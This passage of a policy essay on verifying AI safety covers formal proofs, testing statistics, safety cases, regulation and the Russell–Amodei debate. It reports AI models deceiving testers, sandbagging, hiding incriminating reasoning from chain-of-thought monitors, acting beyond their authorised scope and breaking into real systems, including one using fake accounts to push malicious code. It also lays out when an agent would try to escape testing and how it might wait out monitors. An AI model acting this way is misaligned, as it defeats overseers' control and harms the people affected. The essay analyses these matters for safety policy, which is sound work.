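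A chatbot is hard to verify partly because of its size, and partly because nobody can write an exact description of all the conversations in which it should refuse to help. The designers of the collision-avoidance networks could write exact statements about dangerous encounters because they knew what every input meant, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Russell told the senators that research on formal verification overlapped only slightly with AI research, and that this overlap would have to grow considerably before any formal guarantee of safety was possible.

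Developers could avoid the problem by proving properties of the software around the network instead, such as the judge that Melo and colleagues describe or the container that Kang and Kim recommend. But such software can enforce a limit on access far more easily than it can recognise a harmful idea.

### What cheaper proofs change

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after receiving roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with proofs that the program Lean can check, including one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Readers don't have to trust the model, because Lean checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it.

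One of the oldest objections to formal verification is its cost. Few companies would pay for 20 person-years of work on 8,700 lines of code. If AI systems can write most of the proof, developers could afford to verify many more of the programs that protect AI systems, such as operating systems, gateways and the software that controls access to a model. They could also redo a proof whenever the code changed, which matters for products that change every few weeks.

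The same abilities also help attackers. Kang and Kim point out that the agents in July and the model in October worked in much the same way. A statistical model suggested candidates, and an exact check kept those that succeeded, which were ways into a computer in one case and proofs in the other. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they produce a proof, because an attacker can't break a property that actually holds for the deployed system.

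Even if proofs become easier to produce, they still require a specification and a world model. An AI system could draft both, but no proof checker can confirm that a definition of harm matches what people care about, or that a model of the human body is correct. Letting the system under examination write its own specification would be particularly unwise, because it could leave out a requirement and then give a valid proof that it met the rest. AI might still help people find such gaps, for instance by describing disasters that the specification allows.

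### Proving that a risk is small

A proof could also aim for something less than perfect safety. He and colleagues recommend this for AI systems with a physical body, such as self-driving cars and robots. They contrast proving that a system is safe in every situation with proving that its overall risk is below a chosen limit. They write the second goal like this:

E[f(x)] < θ

Here x is a situation the system might meet, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. E means the average over all situations, weighted by how likely each one is, so E[f(x)] is the probability of failure. The limit θ depends on the use. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues mention one failure in 10,000 items, which is far looser than the limit for aircraft.

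Suppose engineers can prove that a robot is safe in 99.9 per cent of the situations it will meet, and that it fails at most once in 1,000 times in the rest. Its overall risk of failure is then at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This guarantee is useful even though the engineers know the robot will sometimes fail.

This approach suits Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year better than a demand for certainty does. It also fits his proposal with Dalrymple, which allows proofs about probabilities. Even Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a method for recognising harmful machines could have a very small error rate, although they think the rate could never be zero.

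But the proof now depends on knowing how often each situation occurs. If the difficult situations make up 1 per cent of the total instead of 0.1 per cent, the robot's risk could be one in 100,000. He and his colleagues would learn the frequencies from data where they can and assume reasonable worst cases where the surroundings react to the system. Their proposal excludes deliberate attacks, such as malware.

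That restriction is sensible for a warehouse robot, but it excludes much of what worries Russell. If a hostile user, or an AI system whose objective conflicts with its safeguards, could always bring about the difficult 0.1 per cent, the chance of failure could rise to one in 1,000, a thousand times the figure in the proof.

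## Can testing take the place of proof?

An AI developer could argue, as drug companies do, that a system is safe enough if it has behaved well in enough trials, even without a proof. Whether this is right depends on how rare failures have to be and on whether the system will behave in use as it did in tests.

### Three hundred million years without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that such a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

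(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

A developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure to show by testing alone that a system meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Running a million copies at once would cut that to 300 years. Running 300 million would cut it to one year, but would amount to deploying the system before the test was over. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, so they would provide less evidence than independent systems. And if the failure is human extinction, no one would be left to learn from it.

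Testers can look for smaller failures instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Even with a perfect record on those tasks, its true failure rate could still have been one in 18,000. At that rate, the model would fail about 55 times a day if customers gave it a million such tasks daily.

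In 1993 the software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if all you know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who wants more confidence needs to know something besides the test record.

These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to a company's payroll, and the testers never give it that access, ten million clean trials won't reveal the problem. An update can introduce new faults, so testers may have to start counting trials again. An attacker can also deliberately trigger a flaw that random testing would almost never find.

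Testing also works only if someone notices the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

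### The Go program with a blind spot

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, showed in 2023 that an impressive record can be badly misleading. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

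Neither the millions of games KataGo played against itself in training nor its games against ordinary opponents exposed the weakness, which emerged only when someone looked for one. This is a reason to hire attackers as testers, as AI companies do, but testers who find nothing may simply not have been skilled enough.

The weakness was harder to repair than to find. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested three defences. One version of KataGo had trained on positions containing such rings, another had gone through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and the third program used a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the first program, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the reliable new attacks were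 variations on the ring.

Losing a game of Go harms nobody, and the program's developers built it to win against normal play, not to withstand sabotage. But Go should be an easy case, because the rules fit on a page, everyone agrees on what counts as losing, and the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

Russell told the senators about a more troubling possibility, the backdoor. A company that trains a network for a customer can insert one so that a specially constructed input produces whatever output the company wants. Researchers had shown that such a backdoor can be undetectable, so no realistic amount of testing by the customer would reveal it.

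### Models that recognise a test

Even an unintelligent system can behave differently in a test. The biologist Charles Ofria studied simulated organisms that copied themselves inside a computer. He wanted to stop them evolving to copy faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, but they multiplied quickly everywhere else.

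Ofria's test removed the organisms that failed it, so the survivors were the ones that behaved well while he was measuring. The organisms did not plan this. Training an AI model on safety tests can have the same effect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies have merely taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

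Language models can also tell from the details of a task that it is artificial. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, said in a lecture in November 2026 that models "can become aware that they are being tested". He added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

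This makes good results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

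Nine in 43 is a high rate, about 21 per cent, but a tester who stopped after three runs would still have had roughly an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The two explanations have opposite implications for deployment, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

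Asking a model to explain its reasoning helps only if the explanation is honest and complete. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to deliberately underperform on a test without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI points out that the model was following instructions. A model that can do this on request may never choose to do it, but the result means that a low score for dangerous abilities no longer proves that the model lacks them.

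### The model that failed

The best recent argument for testing is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

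Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Within weeks, the next model was worse at this, so a developer can't assume that each version will be safer than the last.

The researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems in London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests that had exposed the problem, because that might not fix the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

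Baronchelli's research shows that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict what they will do together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer who tests agents singly, in pairs and in tens may still not know what 700 will do, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a model deceives its testers even a few times, nobody needs 300 million trials to justify keeping it off the market. But OpenAI caught this model because its deception was visible, and a model that deceived people more skilfully might have passed.

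### Unsafe or uninformative

Russell helped turn this worry into a general argument against relying on tests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), he and Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield consider agents that plan over long periods to get as much reward as possible. People can withhold the reward, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a strong reason to take control from them.

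Testing whether a capable agent would take control if it could is likely to be either unsafe or uninformative. If testers give the agent a real opportunity and it succeeds, they may never regain control. Good behaviour without an opportunity shows only that the agent behaves when it has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Testers could present a fake opportunity, but a capable agent may realise that it is fake and behave well until the test is over.

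The argument depends on how well the agent can tell tests from reality. Suppose it thinks an opportunity to escape has a probability q of being real. A real escape is worth G to it, and being caught in a test costs it L. It will try to escape if

qG > (1 − q)L

If G is 1,000 times as large as L, the agent will try whenever it thinks the opportunity has more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. It will therefore give itself away in the test if it can't tell fake opportunities from real ones, but if it can, it will wait. Testers can build a convincing copy of a company's network, but nobody can do that for the world economy. The largest opportunities are therefore the hardest to fake, and a patient agent could wait for one of them.

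Cohen and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them. This is the clearest reason Russell has given for wanting the control problem solved before anyone builds AGI, rather than just before its release. The argument doesn't apply to every AI system. A program that identifies tumours in X-rays makes no long-term plans and has no goal that passing a test would serve, so developers can learn a lot about it from ordinary trials.

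Testers of current models already face a mild form of the dilemma between realistic tests and safe ones. AISI's exercise showed how Mythos 5 behaved with a live internet connection, but only by exposing outsiders to that behaviour. The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default, which protects the public but makes the tests less like customers' use of the model.

The four incidents that Anthropic found show a different mistake, in which a model takes the real world for a simulation. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model can therefore do real damage in what it has been told is a test. Evaluators could make this mistake more common by persuading models that everything might be a simulation.

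### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in other industries seldom rely on test results alone. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use safety cases to make decisions such as whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance. It suggests that writing out the full argument also helps to expose its weak points.

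*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to write software, and has to show that the agent will not copy itself to an outside computer. With invented numbers, the safety case might look like this:

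| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't get out of its container | It failed in 300 trials, even with expert help | If it fails with help, it will fail without it |
| It wouldn't try | It ignored 300 planted opportunities | It will treat real opportunities the same way |
| Monitors would catch an attempt | They caught 300 staged attempts | Real attempts would look like staged ones |
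| Operators would stop it in time | They succeeded in 300 drills | A real attempt would be no faster than a drill |

The agent escapes only if it tries, it can get out of its container, and either the monitors miss the attempt or the operators respond too slowly. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean trials of each claim show that its failure rate is at most about one in 100. If each trial represented a year of use and the failures were independent, the risk of an escape would be at most about 1/100 × 1/100 × 2/100 per year, or one in 500,000. Showing this by running the complete system would take about 1.5 million years without an escape, whereas the safety case needs only 1,200 trials, 300 for each of its four claims. That risk is still 200 times Russell's limit, but about 1,750 clean trials of each claim, or 7,000 in all, would be enough to meet the limit.

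This is the attraction of a safety case and also its main danger, because the calculation is only as reliable as the last column of the table. An agent that recognised tests might fail on purpose in the first set of trials, ignore the planted opportunities in the second, and know how to avoid the monitors. If there were a one in 1,000 chance of such an agent, the overall risk could be about one in 1,000, however good the other figures looked.

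A safety case can also become a formality, because people who expect to find a system safe tend to miss flaws in the argument that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

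### An argument in eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the same basic structure. It makes eight claims about misalignment in Anthropic's models, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the latter claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment.

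Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't share the same flaw. Anthropic lists possible shared flaws among the report's limitations. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. It also claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, and nobody can convert such wording into a numerical risk like one in 100 million.

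Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

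Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe stops being valid when the model improves. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The evidence behind most of the reassurance so far is therefore getting weaker.

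### What OpenAI adopted

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

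OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system the company then introduced. It covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review, supported by a safety case, before it moves to the next stage, so the requirement applies before staff use as well as before public release.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can reportedly also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a great improvement on the earlier incident, when an agent ran for two and a half hours after getting online. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so a safety case also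 has to show how quickly the company would notice that it needed to give one.

Under OpenAI's plan, a missing or unconvincing safety case can stop a model from advancing. But the company itself decides whether a case is convincing, and the Nimrod inquiry shows why that matters.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, could strengthen the weakest part of these arguments. If researchers could see that a model believed it was being tested, they would know not to rely on its good behaviour, and they could suppress that belief and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often as a result. This is better evidence than any comparison of scores that recognising a test can affect behaviour.

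Researchers once hoped for a complete explanation of how a network works, which would let engineers analyse it part by part, like an aircraft. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on 3 December 2026, reports that this has proved difficult. The team is turning to work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

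Such a monitor would add another layer to a safety case, which would be valuable if it failed for different reasons from the others. A model that controls what it writes in its chain of thought doesn't necessarily control its internal activity. But researchers have to check the translations against cases in which they already know what the model is "thinking", and they set up most of those cases themselves. It is therefore unclear whether the tools would recognise deception that arose in some other way, and researchers couldn't settle that kind of question with the tests either.

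### Would a safety case satisfy Russell?

In December 2023 Russell asked developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators before release, and a good safety case could do that. It can also include mathematical evidence, since Lee and colleagues list formal methods among the types of evidence. Even a proof needs something like a safety case, because somebody has to argue that its assumptions are true of the real machine.

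Russell's principle would be weakened if "acceptably safe" came to mean whatever the developer could show. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often lack a fixed standard and instead argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified as safe itself. Meeting Russell's demand would require a regulator to set the acceptable risk beforehand, someone independent of the company to judge the safety argument, and a serious gap in that argument to keep the system off the market. In October 2026, according to InternetUA, Russell was still calling for compulsory state certification, a requirement that a company could not meet by approving its own safety case.

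Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking safety cases. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside researchers investigate the risks and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. This is good advice for building up the evidence, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do with a model that is ready for release now, and under Russell's rule the regulator would refuse it.

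For a system with limited access and a definite job, a safety case could reasonably satisfy the principle without a complete mathematical proof. For an agent that can plan far ahead and recognise a test, every claim about what it would do needs support beyond its observed behaviour, such as a proof about its container or a reliable view of its internal workings. No developer can yet provide that support for its most capable models. A developer writing an honest safety case for such an agent would therefore have to recommend against deployment.

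## Do companies and governments apply the principle?

Few governments would force a developer to follow such a recommendation. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws about the most capable AI models, but they all allow a company to release a general-purpose model before anyone outside the company accepts that it is safe. Most companies' safety policies also leave the decision to release to the company.

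### Publishing, reporting, auditing and approving

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a policy on how they manage catastrophic risks, called a framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep their promises vague, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

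New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to Russell's rule. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban. California's legislature passed a similar ban in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both bans would still have let developers initially judge the risk of their own models.

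According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. But companies release several models a year, so an audit may come months after a model's release.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. The company doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can later make it restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. That power would be a real deterrent, but using it would come too late if the model had already caused irreversible harm.

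| Law | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside checks | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published | Within 15 days | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published | Within 72 hours | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published | Required | Annual audit from 2028 | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code, most powerful models | Sent to the AI Office | Required | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Not required |

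European law is stricter about narrow AI products than about general-purpose models. A company that sells software for diagnosing disease from scans generally needs a certificate from an independent body first. The same company could release a general-purpose model that reads scans, writes computer viruses and gives legal advice without one, provided it didn't market the model as a medical device. If the aim is to control the most dangerous systems, the stricter rules should apply to general-purpose models, though narrow products are easier to inspect.

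China comes closest to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who in practice can hold a product back. One technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent on test questions that a model should refuse. Many of these questions are about politics, and a 5 per cent failure rate is far above Russell's limit of one in 100 million. But China's system shows that a country can require permission before release and still have a thriving AI industry.

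### Models held back without a licensing law

American officials have also stopped releases, even though no law requires a licence. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

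These cases weaken the claim that governments can't hold back a finished product in a fast-moving industry, but they are a poor model for Russell's rule. The officials acted because the models could do dangerous things, not because the companies had failed to show that the models were safe. A company also couldn't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the officials.

Russell used the Anthropic case to argue for a more orderly approach in a *Guardian* column of 17 June, summarised in AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). He called for a licensing regime with minimum safety standards that developers would have to meet before they build and release their most advanced systems. This goes further than his 2023 Senate proposals, which focused on release.

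### What the companies promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

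The overall scores are a poor guide to whether a company would hold back a model, but some of the individual criteria are more useful. One is whether the company has a clear policy of halting development if its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50 per cent each, and the other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less. Even the leaders' promises had gaps. For example, xAI did not commit to a shutdown, writing only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

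Several companies also measured danger relative to their competitors. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could make Meta's acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices, and Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a model with similar abilities without them. This has some logic, since one more dangerous model may add little risk, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Russell's limit on risk is absolute and does not depend on what competitors do.

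None of the twelve frameworks set a maximum acceptable probability for harm of a given severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't specify an acceptable probability for it. Google DeepMind didn't set an acceptable level of risk for models that pursue the wrong goals. An outsider therefore couldn't use these frameworks to check whether a company met a limit like Russell's, even if someone could measure the risk.

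Outsiders had little power. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised that external auditors would check each year whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. At OpenAI, a safety committee advised the leadership, but the leadership could decide without it. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions.

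Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires. The documents have also changed. The Future of Life Institute complains in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development. By contrast, OpenAI has started requiring safety cases, although it judges them itself.

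### The safety car and the certificate

In his letter of September 2026, Amodei tried to do better than these voluntary promises. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI breakout in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

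He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

According to InternetUA, he compared his plan to the safety car in Formula One, which comes out in dangerous conditions and makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. The plan has three steps:

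1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
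3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei borrowed the first step from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. He committed Anthropic to it immediately, without waiting for competitors.

Russell replied that the safety car was the wrong comparison, because safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. Suppose a new model needs three years of safety research and the slowdown provides two. Amodei's plan doesn't make clear what should happen then, whereas Russell's rule would delay deployment until the third year of research is done. Under that rule, the industry's speed depends on how quickly developers can produce evidence of safety, so nobody has to choose it.

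Russell also found that he and Amodei agreed on more than the safety car suggests. Amodei wrote that models reaching a certain level of capability should need certificates showing that they meet particular safety criteria. InternetUA reports that Russell considered this essentially the same as the long-discussed red-lines approach.

He is right if a model without a certificate has to stay off the market and someone other than the developer issues the certificate. A separate limit on the speed of releases would then be largely unnecessary. But a release certificate doesn't control what a company does with a model in its own laboratory. Amodei's plan has an advantage here because his evaluators would be present during training. Russell's June proposal to license systems before they are built would also cover this gap.

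In November Amodei outlined possible legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators like those in his first step. The legislation would also include speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and a wider effort to pace progress. The tests and audits would amount to certification if a failed audit blocked a release, but certification isn't a separate element.

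Amodei still disagrees with Russell in the November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Development therefore continues unless the company becomes convinced that AI can't be built safely. Russell would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince other people that a powerful system is safe before deploying it.

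### If one company stops alone

Russell accepts that a company that waits for proof may lose its market to one that doesn't. In Faggella's podcast *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, he compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. He proposes that governments set and enforce red lines.

Whether the race really is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the companies think it is. Suppose two companies each have a model that they can't yet prove safe. If both wait, they share the market and each gets 5. If only one releases its model, that company gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both release, each gets 5. Once either company has released a model, there is also some chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100, and a second release doesn't change that chance. With these invented numbers, one company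 can expect the following:

| Chance of disaster | The company's choice | Result if its rival waits | Result if its rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Wait | 5 | −1 |
| 1 per cent | Release | 9 | 4 |
| 10 per cent | Wait | 5 | −10 |
| 10 per cent | Release | 0 | −5 |

If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. Each company gains by breaking a promise to wait, so such a promise does little, and only a penalty will stop them from releasing.

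If the risk is 10 per cent, a company does best by copying its rival. It will wait as long as it is sure that its rival is waiting too, so reliable inspection might be enough. This supports Amodei's first step and weakens the excuse of executives who put the risk at 10 per cent or more and say that competition forces them to continue. By their own estimates, they should be pressing hard for inspectors in every laboratory, including their own.

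Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are less of a burden than losing good engineers, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to keep its main product off the market for years.

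Amodei admits that leading the race also speeds up the whole field, and his critics think this is the larger effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The Future of Life Institute cites evidence from METR that Anthropic's use of AI to build AI had made its development nearly twice as fast. The institute wants Anthropic to stop this immediately and to campaign for a law that makes its competitors stop too. A company in the lead can slow down more easily than one that is behind, but it would soon lose its lead if it stopped alone.

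### Washington and Beijing

Governments face a similar choice, and Russell argues that they share an interest in control, because a superintelligent machine won't help the country that built it if people lose control of it. He thinks governments should see that they are in the lower half of the table, where each wants to wait if the others do.

According to InternetUA, President Trump has called fears of catastrophe and human extinction "fake", described AI and its data centres as the oil of the coming decades, and said that legal restrictions would weaken the United States and help China. Someone who believes this has little reason to seek an agreement, even one that everybody would keep. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed a similar view at a conference in September, where his advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits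 to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu summed up the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

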